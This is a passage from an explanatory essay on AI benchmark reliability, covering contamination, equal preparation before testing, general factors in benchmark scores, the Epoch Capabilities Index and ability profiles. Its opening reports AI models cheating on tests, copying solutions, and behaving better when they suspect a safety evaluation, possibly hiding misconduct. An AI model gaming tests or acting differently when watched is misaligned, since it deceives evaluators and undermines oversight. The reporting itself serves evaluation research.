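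Models other than GPT-5.6 Sol have also tried to cheat. Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy* quotes a July 2026 statement by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models: "Every model we have tested for this behaviour attempted to cheat." The statement does not show how often they did so. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had dropped SWE-bench Pro before OpenAI's audit because some models copied existing solutions.

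### Models that recognise a test

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. If it behaves better when it suspects a safety test, it will look safer than it is. Holding back on a test of ability would make its score too low. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment, but this alone doesn't show that its score changed.

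The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes two reasons a model may suspect it is being tested. The task itself may raise suspicion, as an unusually high-stakes request might, or the surroundings may look artificial. If users give the model the same tasks in ordinary use, it should be just as suspicious there, so the test still represents its ordinary behaviour. Suspicion caused by artificial surroundings is a bigger problem because it occurs only in the test. To separate the two, the institute's researchers compared records of models in real deployments with the test versions.

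That comparison is possible only for tasks people already give to models, which exclude many of the dangerous situations testers care about. It also detects only suspicion the model reveals. METR worries that training away visible misconduct may make models better at hiding it.

### New items, audits and error bars

Private test items protect against contamination. OpenAI now favours benchmarks such as GDPval, for which experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results. This is expensive, and outsiders can't check the items, so faulty grading may go uncorrected for longer than in a public test. The protection also fails if the company whose model is being tested keeps the items and trains on them.

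Testers who write new items don't need to keep the old ones secret, but the new set may be easier or harder. A model that scores 70 percent on last year's items and 75 percent on this year's hasn't necessarily improved. Testers can compare the sets' difficulty by giving both to the same models, but those models may have seen the old items in training.

Auditing the grading helps with faults that lower scores as well as those that raise them, but an audit can miss faults. Each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified had passed a check by three engineers before six or more engineers found faults in 82 of them. OpenAI notes that AI models now make such checks easier. Later, experts may struggle to write correct answers at all as tests reach the limits of their knowledge.

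Error bars show how much a score might change with a different sample of items, but not how far it is off because of contamination or a faulty scoring rule. METR's interval of 5 to 40 hours assumes that cheating should count as failure. If METR had published only that interval, readers would have underestimated the uncertainty.

### Equal preparation before testing

Training can prepare a model for a benchmark without including any of the benchmark's items. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task" and don't consider it malpractice. A developer might train a model on many mathematics problems because customers want help with mathematics. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranked web documents by their similarity to benchmark items and trained models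 on the highest-ranked ones. Even these documents were only moderately similar to the items, so a search for copies would have found little.

Practice for a benchmark raises a model's score, and whether that makes the score misleading depends on what it is used to show. The score can still show that a model can solve school mathematics problems, since practice is part of how the model learned to solve them. It may mislead when used to show that one model is more capable than another in general, because the weaker model could have scored higher through more practice. Chollet's definition of intelligence counts such practice as experience for the same reason.

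Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues proposed giving all models the same additional training before testing them. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They trained a separate copy of each model for each benchmark, 1,464 copies in total, using the benchmark's own training examples, and then tested it on other items. They compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's tau:

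τ = (C − D) ÷ (C + D)

C is the number of pairs of models that two benchmarks put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Without the additional training, τ averaged 0.52, which means that two benchmarks put 76 percent of model pairs in the same order on average. With the training, τ averaged 0.76, which corresponds to 88 percent. τ rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Between the two mathematics benchmarks, it rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

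The additional training might have produced this agreement by making the models more alike. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured how well the models predicted new text from 2025 before the additional training. Among models without instruction training, the ranking on this measure already agreed well with the later benchmark rankings (τ = 0.78), so the later rankings seem to reflect something the models had beforehand. The agreement was weaker for models with instruction training (τ = 0.51).

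The choice of training examples can affect a model's benchmark score. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained one model on 1,000 examples from different collections, and its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. Their alternative trains the model on one solved example and then on the benchmark's own questions without the answers. The model answers each question several times, and the method rewards it for giving its most common answer.

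Wang and Heckel applied this to the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions that other teams had trained further to improve its reasoning. Those versions led the original by 27 points on average, but the lead almost disappeared after equal preparation. To check that the models were not just adapting to particular questions, they trained the models on half of a test and scored them on the other half, and the results were nearly the same.

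They conclude that many reported gains in reasoning came from familiarity with the task. This is plausible because a single solved example can't teach much mathematics, but the practice on the test questions may also have improved the original model's reasoning. Versions trained on the output of the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 kept a lead, so familiarity doesn't explain all of the gains.

Outsiders often can't prepare models equally, because some companies make it hard for customers to train their models and many benchmarks have no training examples. Zhang and colleagues tested only models with up to 14 billion parameters, so their results may not hold for the leading systems of 2026.

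### Rankings and absolute scores

Moritz Hardt, a co-author of the studies by Dominguez-Olmedo and Zhang, argues that the rankings benchmarks produce are sounder than the scores. He makes this case in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (October 2026) summarised his view of benchmarks as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable".

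Hardt also cites ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images that matches ImageNet in size but was designed to be as different from it as possible. Researchers trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch and got the same ranking as on ImageNet. For language tasks, *Benchmark Transparency* (2024) found that changing the mix of test items affected rankings less than scores. Such results are to be expected when a fault affects every model about equally. If a tenth of the answer key is wrong, for example, all the scores are off, but the best model will probably still come first.

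Contamination and practice don't affect every model equally, and Hardt accepts that this threatens the rankings of language models. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared rankings on tests of common sense with rankings on tasks that should require it. Models typically moved six or seven places between the two rankings, and the top three were seldom the same. Only some of the models had received instruction training, so unequal preparation may explain part of the disagreement.

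Rankings of language models are therefore best supported when all the models have had the same preparation. Such rankings compare what models can do after further training, so they should be useful to a company that plans to train a model on its own data. Someone who wants to use a model as it is needs to know how well it performs now, and a model that has had more preparation may be the better choice.

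## Whether one number can summarise an AI system's ability

Benchmarks for different abilities often rank models in a similar order, and the rankings agree more when all the models have had equal preparation. If the rankings agreed perfectly, one number could replace the list of scores. Psychologists have argued for over a century about whether one number can replace a person's scores on many tests. Their main tool is factor analysis, a family of methods that find a few dimensions to account for the correlations among many tests. The general factor is the single dimension that accounts for most of the variation the tests share.

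### Extracting a general factor

Researchers start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They put every column on the same scale, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and calculate the correlation between each pair of columns. Here is a made-up result for four benchmarks:

| | Algebra | Geometry | Coding | Debugging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 1 | .8 | .5 | .5 |
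| Geometry | .8 | 1 | .5 | .5 |
| Coding | .5 | .5 | 1 | .8 |
| Debugging | .5 | .5 | .8 | 1 |

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the four scores that varies most from model to model, when the squares of the weights must add up to 1. This sum is the first component. Here every benchmark gets a weight of ½, because each has the same pattern of correlations with the others. The variance of the sum then equals the total of any row of the correlation table, 1 + .8 + .5 + .5 = 2.8. The four scores have a total variance of 4, so the first component accounts for 2.8 ÷ 4, or 70 percent, of the variance.

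The second component is the sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first. Here it contrasts the two mathematics benchmarks with the two coding benchmarks. Its variance is 1 + .8 − .5 − .5 = 0.8, or 20 percent of the total. Two smaller components account for the variance left after the first two.

Suppose a model is one standard deviation above average in algebra and geometry and average in coding and debugging. Its score on the first component is ½(1 + 1 + 0 + 0) = 1. A model that is one standard deviation above average in coding and debugging and average in algebra and geometry also scores 1, and only the second component distinguishes the two models.

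Even if four benchmarks were uncorrelated, each component would account for 25 percent of the variation, and chance correlations in a small sample would push the first component higher. Researchers therefore use parallel analysis, which compares each component with those from random tables of the same size and keeps only the ones that are clearly larger. Percentages from different methods are also not directly comparable. Principal component analysis divides up all the variation, including variation specific to one benchmark, such as the effect of its answer format. Factor analysis in the narrower sense estimates that specific variation separately, and its users often report only a share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common.

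### A summary or a cause

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on quite different ones. He attributed this to a single general intelligence, g, which he thought of as mental energy. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews the later evidence. A single component typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in human test scores. General factors from separately constructed sets of tests correlate above .95, and these factors help predict job performance and success at school.

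Godfrey Thomson proposed another explanation in 1916, in which tests correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of smaller processes. Suppose a mind has 100 independent processes of equal importance, and each test uses 60 of them. Two tests picked at random would share about 36 processes, so their scores would correlate at about 36 ÷ 60, or .6. Factor analysis would find a strong general factor even if no single process contributed to every test.

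Mutualism, a theory from 2006, attributes the correlations to development, during which abilities that start out separate strengthen one another. For example, a large vocabulary makes reading easier, and reading adds to the vocabulary.

Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, the component that researchers calculate, from psychological g, a single ability that causes the correlations between test scores. Under Thomson's theory and mutualism, the component exists but the single ability does not, so g summarises scores without causing them, much as a share index summarises prices. If a single ability does cause the scores, improving it should improve all of them, whereas if they reflect overlapping processes, training some of those processes will improve only the scores on tests that use them.

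### The general factor in AI benchmarks

In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac looked for a general factor in the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests. As Kearns recounts, they began with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates. They tried to group the tests by abilities from human theory, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but none of these groupings fit the scores acceptably. A factor common to all the tests accounted for about 66 percent of the variation. According to Krakauer, they thought this factor reflected achievement more than intelligence.

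*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which accounted for 75 percent of the variation, and every benchmark correlated with it at more than .76. The team regarded this partly as a weakness of the benchmarks, since many seem to measure the same thing.

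Researchers gave ten models three tests from neuropsychology. The combined result correlated .86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, but the picture version of a Raven-type matrix test hardly correlated with that average (.09). With so few models, the matrix result is uncertain. Still, a general factor can only reflect the tests included in the analysis, and a set of similar tests will produce a strong factor.

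Krakauer investigated whether the general factor changes as models develop. He collected published scores for 39 models, of which 19 had results on all five of his main benchmarks. The first component accounted for 90 percent of the variation among those 19. He then divided the models by release date and used four benchmarks:

| Release period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
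| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer links the fall from 92 to 64 percent to the arrival of models such as o1 and DeepSeek R1, which reason at length before answering. But the 64 percent figure rests on four models, too few for a parallel analysis. When he shuffled the scores of seven models at random, the first component still reached 64 percent one time in twenty, and with four models this would happen much more often. The figure is therefore compatible with a strong general factor, a weak one or none, and Krakauer calls the result descriptive.

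A sounder comparison uses five benchmarks and seven models per period. The first component's share of the variance fell from 92 percent in the period up to March 2024 to 77 percent in the next. Krakauer argues that models really had diverged, because each period was too short for general progress to affect the result. But the earlier period lasted 13 months and the later one about six, so general progress may have raised the earlier figure more.

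His results do not show that abilities trade off against one another once the general factor is removed, as he also claims, with models gaining in coding at the expense of knowledge. He found that 7 of the 10 correlations turned negative after he subtracted the first component, with an average of −.24, but the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. If five benchmarks all correlate equally, it leaves every pair with a correlation of exactly −.25. In the made-up matrix, it would change the correlation between algebra and coding from .5 to −.67, even though no model became worse at algebra by learning to code.

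Some pairs of benchmarks were still positively correlated, such as competition mathematics with difficult science questions (.59) and grade-school mathematics with short coding problems (.53). This suggests that the benchmarks differ in how much hard reasoning they require, though the sample of 19 models is small.

### Correlations without a common mechanism

A general factor can appear simply because scores in different fields all rise over time. Suppose developers buy separate training data for mathematics, law and coding, and each collection raises scores in its own field by ten points a year. Across several years of models, the three scores would correlate almost perfectly, even though nothing learned in one field helps in another.

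Krakauer found that release date accounted for 47 to 72 percent of the variation on individual benchmarks. When he removed a straight-line time trend from the scores of his 19 models, the share of variation explained by the first component fell from 90 to 77 percent. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) made a similar adjustment to newer data, and the share of common variation fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent. The confidence interval for that change runs from a rise of about 5 points to a fall of about 33, so its size is very uncertain. Removing the trend also removes real improvement in later models.

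Other shared causes remain after such an adjustment. Models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and developers know the popular benchmarks and try to do well on all of them. The models are also not an independent sample, because several may be versions of one original and a company may release only those that did well in its own tests. Ten related models therefore provide less evidence than ten developed separately.

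Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) leaves the explanation open. Companies may work on each field separately and make sure that every release improves in most of them, or there may be an underlying general capability, possibly the length of text over which a model can reason coherently.

Correlations among finished models cannot settle whether one number can summarise an AI system's ability. A better test would train copies of one model on a single field and check which other fields improve. Some evidence already suggests that improvements carry over. Epoch AI reports that models have become better at puzzles from a game it keeps secret, although developers are unlikely to have trained them on that game. Rankings of models also agree more closely after equal preparation, which suggests that models differ in something general. Neither finding shows that this general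 difference is a single ability.

### Separating size from ability

Model size is another shared cause, and Kearns tried to separate it from ability. He used 4,395 models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which includes logic puzzles, counting and sarcasm detection. In an ordinary factor analysis, one dominant factor accounted for 72 percent of the common variation. Size accounted for about 47 percent of the differences between models on that factor.

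His alternative has two steps, which we can simplify to:

ability = w × log(size) + other influences

transformed score = L × ability + error

Here w is the effect of size on an ability, and L is the loading of a task on that ability. The model estimates several abilities at once. Apart from constants, the transformed score is log((b − c) ÷ (1 − b)), where b is the proportion of correct answers and c is the proportion expected from guessing. On a task with two options, a score of 75 percent correct becomes 0, 95 percent becomes about 2.2 and 97 percent becomes about 2.75. The transformation stretches differences near the top of the scale, where raw scores bunch together.

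With both changes, three factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41, 36 and 14 percent of the common variation. This fits Kearns's view that the dominant factor had only stood in for size, but he found nearly the same three main factors, with 41, 37 and 14 percent, when he used the transformed scores and left out size. The transformation, rather than the size term, therefore seems to have split the dominant factor. His method also lets the factors correlate, so a general factor could still underlie them.

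Size explains only part of why models that do well on one task tend to do well on others. When Kearns subtracted the score he would expect for a model's size from its actual score, the average correlation between tasks fell from .64 to .48.

Separating size from ability might also help predict scores on new tasks. Kearns hid one task at a time, estimated the models' abilities from the other 18, and used the lowest 80 percent of scores on the hidden task to predict the highest 20 percent. The mean squared error averaged 1.16 with his method and 1.47 with principal components. If the methods were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 64 percent of the time. His method is a sensible way to include what we know about size, but this experiment does not show that it predicts better.

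### When structural and predictive tests disagree

Researchers can check whether one number is enough by counting factors or by trying to predict scores. Zhu used both methods on the same data and got different answers.

Zhu was interested in four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid work or require a model to use tools over many steps. A leaderboard has good reason to list them separately only if they add information that a general score lacks. The data came from Artificial Analysis's leaderboard on 6 July 2026, where 96 configurations (each a model with a particular setting, such as high reasoning effort) had results on all 12 benchmarks.

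In the structural test, parallel analysis kept only one factor after an adjustment for release date, so the economic benchmarks did not form a separate one. Even before the adjustment, the first component accounted for 9.53 of the 12 units of variance, while the second accounted for 0.91, well below the 1.57 needed to stand out from random data.

The predictive test hid each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11. The average of those 11 accounted for 77 percent of the variation in the hidden scores. Three factors accounted for 81 percent and reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95 percent confidence interval 0.019 to 0.055), so by this test one number omits some information useful for predicting scores.

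Both answers can be right, because a dimension can be too small to stand out from noise and still improve a prediction. In the made-up matrix, parallel analysis would keep only one factor, since the second component's variance of 0.8 is too small. But if we hide the algebra scores and predict them from the other three benchmarks, their average accounts for 49 percent of the variation in algebra, while the best weighted sum, which relies mostly on geometry, accounts for 66 percent.

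The improvement does not show that the economic benchmarks measure something distinct. Three factors also predicted the other eight benchmarks better, by an average of 0.048. Zhu hid only one economic benchmark at a time, so the other three could help predict it. The result also depended on the statistical method. Linear methods predicted better with the three factors, while methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall, predicted better with the average. Zhu had specified the hypotheses in advance but not the method.

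Zhu recommends that the makers of a new benchmark report both tests. If their benchmark passes only the predictive test, they can claim that it shares some structure with other benchmarks beyond the general score, but not that they have found a separate ability.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A simple average of benchmark scores stops working as a long-term measure once new benchmarks replace saturated ones, because a 2023 model and a 2026 model may have no benchmark in common. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. It draws on nearly 40 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

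Each benchmark has a response curve, which gives the score to expect from a model with a given ECI. The curve is logistic, as in the item response model, but it describes a whole benchmark instead of one item. We can write such a curve as

expected score = 1/(1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's ECI, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the steepness of the curve. When C equals D, the expected score is one half. On a steep curve, a small gain in ECI raises the score a lot, so the benchmark saturates quickly. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* lists a version of GPT-5 mini with an ECI of about 142, which scored 78 percent on a mock mathematics competition and 19 percent on the harder FrontierMath.

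A statistical procedure estimates the tests' difficulties and the models' abilities together from overlapping test results. Suppose the oldest of three models scores 50 percent on test 1, the second scores 73 percent on test 1 and 27 percent on test 2, and the newest scores 50 percent on test 2. If a is 0.1 for both tests, the second model's ability is about 10 points above the oldest model's, and test 2's difficulty is about 10 points above the second model's ability. The newest model's ability matches test 2's difficulty, so it is about 20 points above the oldest model's, although the two never took the same test.

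This chain of comparisons holds only if both tests measure the same general ability. If test 1 is mostly knowledge and test 2 mostly coding, the middle model's scores partly reflect how good it is at each, which distorts the comparison between the other two models. Using many overlapping models and benchmarks reduces this distortion. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results for each model.

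The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. Epoch AI chose them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have 130 and GPT-5 would have 150. As with IQ, ratios between values are meaningless, so GPT-5 is not 15 percent more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Differences are more meaningful, because in theory a rise from 100 to 110 represents as much progress as a rise from 140 to 150.

The essay *General capability* objects that benchmark data may show only how the models rank. The spacing of models on the ECI does depend on the choice of a logistic curve. If we stretched the upper part of the scale and adjusted every response curve to match, the predicted benchmark scores would stay the same, but recent progress would look faster.

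Even if we accept the scale, equal steps in ECI need not be equal steps in anything we care about. Epoch AI estimated at the index's launch that a gain of 5 points was associated with roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. Suppose three models released a year apart have ECIs of 130, 140 and 150, and the first has a time horizon of one hour. The others would then have time horizons of about 4 and 16 hours, so progress would accelerate when measured in hours even though ECI rose by the same amount each year.

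The index also reflects faults in its benchmarks, including scores inflated by heavy training for the tests. Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do more of this training, so those models may be further behind the leaders than the index suggests. Epoch AI runs some tests itself to counter selective reporting by companies, but this does not remove the effect of training for the tests. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the underlying research as "just an early attempt". Google DeepMind, whose own models appear in such comparisons, funded and collaborated on the research.

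### What a single index can be used for

An index such as the ECI is most useful for comparing models over several years, when no single benchmark can cover the whole range of ability. It can also reveal a change in the pace of progress, provided that the change does not depend on how the index is scaled. It also gives a reasonable first guess at a model's score on a benchmark it has not been tested on. In Zhu's data, even a plain average of the other benchmark scores predicted most of the variation.

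A single score is less useful for choosing between models released at about the same time. Much of the variation in the general factor follows release date, so these models will tend to have similar scores, and their particular strengths matter more. A company that wants help with debugging will learn more from debugging results than from a small difference in overall score.

Epoch AI notes that a specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own domain. Someone who needs to know whether a model can find security flaws therefore has to test it on that task, whatever its ECI.

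## Profiles of abilities in place of a single score

To keep a total from hiding what a specialised system does well, researchers can report a capability profile, a set of separate ability estimates, instead. A profile also shows how much a ranking depends on the way someone combined the scores. Suppose system A scores 90 on one ability and 40 on another, and system B scores 60 and 65:

| Weights of the two abilities | A | B |
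|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 65 | 62.5 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 60 | 63 |

A leads if the first ability has more than about 45 percent of the weight, and otherwise B leads. The systems are the same in both rows, so the ranking comes from the weights.

If one system scores at least as high as another on every ability and higher on at least one, it dominates the other, and the weights cannot affect their ranking. Dominance is rare when abilities are unrelated. With ten such abilities, the chance that one of two similar systems beats the other on all ten is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in 500. Dominance is more common when scores on different abilities rise and fall together, so the weights then matter less.

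### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that any choice of weights is arbitrary. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to sort them into types or decide how much each type should count. If one formula gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another formula that is about as plausible will give a very different result.

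"Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence" calls the usual human pattern of strengths and weaknesses "familiar intelligence". It argues that AI is likely to have "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and worse than human at others, in combinations not found in people. This builds on Susan Schneider's idea of "savant systems", AI systems with some abilities far above the human level and some below it.

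If intelligence is better described by a profile of abilities than by a single score, one absurd error is weak evidence about a system's other abilities. A program that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has made an error no person would make. But people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence. A high IQ score is equally weak evidence about a system's other abilities, as Dowe and Hernández-Orallo had already argued.

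Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that a single scale loses a huge amount of information to the extent that abilities correlate weakly. They cite the psychologist Howard Gardner's view that human intellectual skills correlate poorly, but human test scores correlate well enough to produce a strong general factor. AI benchmark scores correlate even more strongly. In Zhu's data on 96 model configurations, every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of .79. If every pair correlated at exactly .79, the averages of two separate sets of six benchmarks would correlate at about .96. Most plausible weightings of these benchmarks would therefore rank the configurations in much the same order, although closely matched ones could change places.

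For these benchmarks, this is good evidence against the claim that a single scale must lose a lot of information. But it doesn't count against strange intelligence, because the correlations compare models with one another, not with people. Suppose three models score 70, 80 and 90 on writing and 5, 10 and 15 on remembering last week's conversation. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, so one number is enough to rank the models. Yet all three write well and remember almost nothing, which is rare in people. Also, none of Zhu's 12 main benchmarks included images, and earlier models did much worse on visual IQ questions than on verbal ones.

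### Rating what each item demands

Most test items require several abilities at once, which makes it hard to estimate each one separately. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2025) address this by rating how much of each ability an item requires. The study later appeared in *Nature*, according to Microsoft's *ADeLe*.

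The team wrote 18 scales, each running from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual an item is and how long it takes. A single item can be at different levels on different scales. One well-known puzzle might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. In it, Sally leaves her marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test taker has to say where Sally will look.

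GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales, using written descriptions and three example items for each level. It also rated how hard each answer was to guess.

The team then gave the items to 15 language models, ranging from the old and weak Babbage-002 to OpenAI's o1. To estimate a model's knowledge of natural science, they used only items on which no other demand was higher than the demand for natural science. Otherwise a model might fail because of, say, difficult arithmetic. They fitted a curve to the results, much like the one in the item response model:

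P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(s(d − a)))

where d is the level of demand, a is the model's ability (the level at which it succeeds half the time) and s is how steeply success falls as demand rises. Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science, so it should solve more than half of the items at level 4 and fewer than half at level 5.

An ability estimated this way depends much less on the mix of items than an average score does. Llama-3.1-405B solved 62 percent of the natural science items. If the team had included each level-5 item 500 times, that figure would have dropped below 40 percent, but the model's estimated ability would still have been 4.3. Testing more models would not change this estimate either, whereas a deviation IQ depends on the norm group.

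Repeating this for every scale gives a profile of 18 abilities. Zhou and colleagues give a simplified example of a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 and an item with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. We should expect the model to fail, because the item demands 4 of the second ability and the model has only 2, and its surplus in the third ability doesn't make up for that.

In the study, a model's knowledge depended mostly on its size. Models trained to reason at length did better at logical and quantitative reasoning and at identifying relevant information. They also did better at understanding other minds, but only about 300 items tested that ability.

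The ratings can reveal faults in benchmarks too. For example, a set of civil service exam questions meant to measure logical reasoning also draws considerably on several other abilities, so differences in scores partly reflect those abilities. Some tests of reasoning about time cover such a narrow range of demands that they can hardly separate strong models from weak ones.

### Predicting success on new items

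For each language model, the team trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict success directly from an item's 19 ratings. These main predictions did not use the models' profiles, although one could also predict success by comparing a profile with an item's demands. The team compared this method with a Llama model trained to predict success from the question's text, and with a random forest that used a numerical summary of the question's words. The table gives the AUC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect prediction), averaged over the 15 language models with more weight on the more accurate ones.

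| Items to predict | Demand ratings | Trained Llama | Word summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from the same tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Items from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Items from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The demand ratings had no advantage on familiar tasks but predicted better on unfamiliar ones. Their probabilities were also more accurate, with an average error of about 4 percentage points on new benchmarks, compared with 12 for the trained Llama model.

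An AUC of 0.75 means that if we randomly pick one item a model solved and one it failed, the method will give the failed item the higher chance of success about a quarter of the time. For o1, the most accurate model in the study, the AUC on new benchmarks was only 0.71, which Zhou and colleagues attribute partly to a shortage of very hard items. They also found that six of the dimensions predicted success about as well as all 19. The predictions support rating demands, but they don't show that we need 18 separate scales.

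### How reliable the ratings are

To check GPT-4o's ratings, Zhou and colleagues had people rate 900 items, 50 for each scale, with three raters per item. They measured agreement with an index that is 1 if all raters choose the same level and about 0 if they choose levels at random. Agreement among the raters averaged .83, which on a six-level scale corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.7 levels. The raters then discussed the items on which they differed by two levels or more, and settled the rest by majority vote. Agreement between the resulting ratings and GPT-4o's averaged .86 and was lowest for applied science, at .75.

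All five raters were co-authors of the study, so they may have shared an understanding of the scales that outsiders lack. The index can also make a scale look more reliable than it is when most items belong at one or two levels, because raters will usually agree even if they can't tell the harder items apart. The team reduced this problem by including at least three items from every level. The predictions provide separate evidence that the ratings capture something about difficulty. But a rating could predict failure without measuring the intended ability, for example if GPT-4o gave higher ratings to anything that looked complicated.

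The team calls the scales absolute, meaning that a model's ability doesn't depend on which other models took the test. The levels are still defined by how many people could solve an item. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 1,000 should be able to solve an item at level 4, and one in 10,000 at level 5. Zhou and colleagues used education statistics as a guide but did not test people on the items to confirm these rates. They also intend the scales to be ratio scales, on which level 4 is twice as demanding as level 2, but they did not test this.

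Abilities above 5 are especially uncertain because the ratings stop there. To fit the curves, the team assumed that every model fails at level 20 and gave this assumption half of the total weight. A difference between abilities of 5.5 and 6 may therefore be a poor guide to how the two models would do on harder items.

### Ten areas from human psychology

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, base their profile on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities. One of them, Kevin McGrew, helped to develop it. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult." They divide this into ten areas worth 10 percent each, and a system with 100 percent is an AGI. In October 2025 they published scores for GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025:

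| Area (10 percent each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The definition describes tasks rather than setting a fixed benchmark, and anyone can judge whether a system can do them using the best tests available at the time. This makes the definition less vulnerable to saturation, but two examiners may give the same system different scores.

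GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 in every area, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. The weights do affect how close GPT-5 seems to AGI, because it has 90 percent of the available points in the first four areas and 35 percent in the other six.

One objection is that the areas come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which is based on correlations among people's test scores. Without measurement invariance, we can't assume that an area means the same thing in a machine as in a person. Zhou and colleagues doubt that working memory and processing speed are very informative about AI systems, but these two areas make up a fifth of Hendrycks and colleagues' total.

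The theory also doesn't settle which abilities to include. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that McGrew listed 16 broad abilities, and that Hendrycks and colleagues left out the six physical or sensory ones. They wanted to measure the mind rather than the body. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) uses the same theory but gives half the total to sensory and motor ability. With those weights, a system that was perfect in every cognitive area but could not sense or move would score 50 percent.

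Areas of human ability suit a definition of human-level AI because the aim is to compare a system with people. They also make it harder to tailor the definition to a particular system. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the theory behind these areas existed before the dispute about AGI, so nobody can quietly drop an area after seeing a system fail at it. It adds that the choices of how to adapt the tests, weight the areas and certify the result came later and were specific to AI. The theory's long history therefore doesn't justify giving every area a weight of 10 percent.

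Another objection is that the total is again a single number. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that can't retain anything new deserves to be called generally intelligent, however many points it gets for speed. Hendrycks and colleagues also point out that a system could score 90 percent with no long-term memory storage and be severely limited by its "amnesia", so they recommend reporting the profile along with the total.

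They also compare a mind to an engine that is only as good as its weakest parts. But their formula is an arithmetic mean, as *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes, so strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would be stricter. But it would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of zero because neither can store long-term memories, so it would not show any of GPT-5's improvements.

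Even the zero for memory storage depends on a judgment about what counts as memory. Developers can partly make up for missing memory by giving a model long records of earlier work. Hendrycks and colleagues regard this as a workaround that hides a weakness and becomes impractical over days or weeks. But if a system could reliably use such records for months, it would be hard to deny that it remembered, even though people remember differently.

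### Generality in place of intelligence

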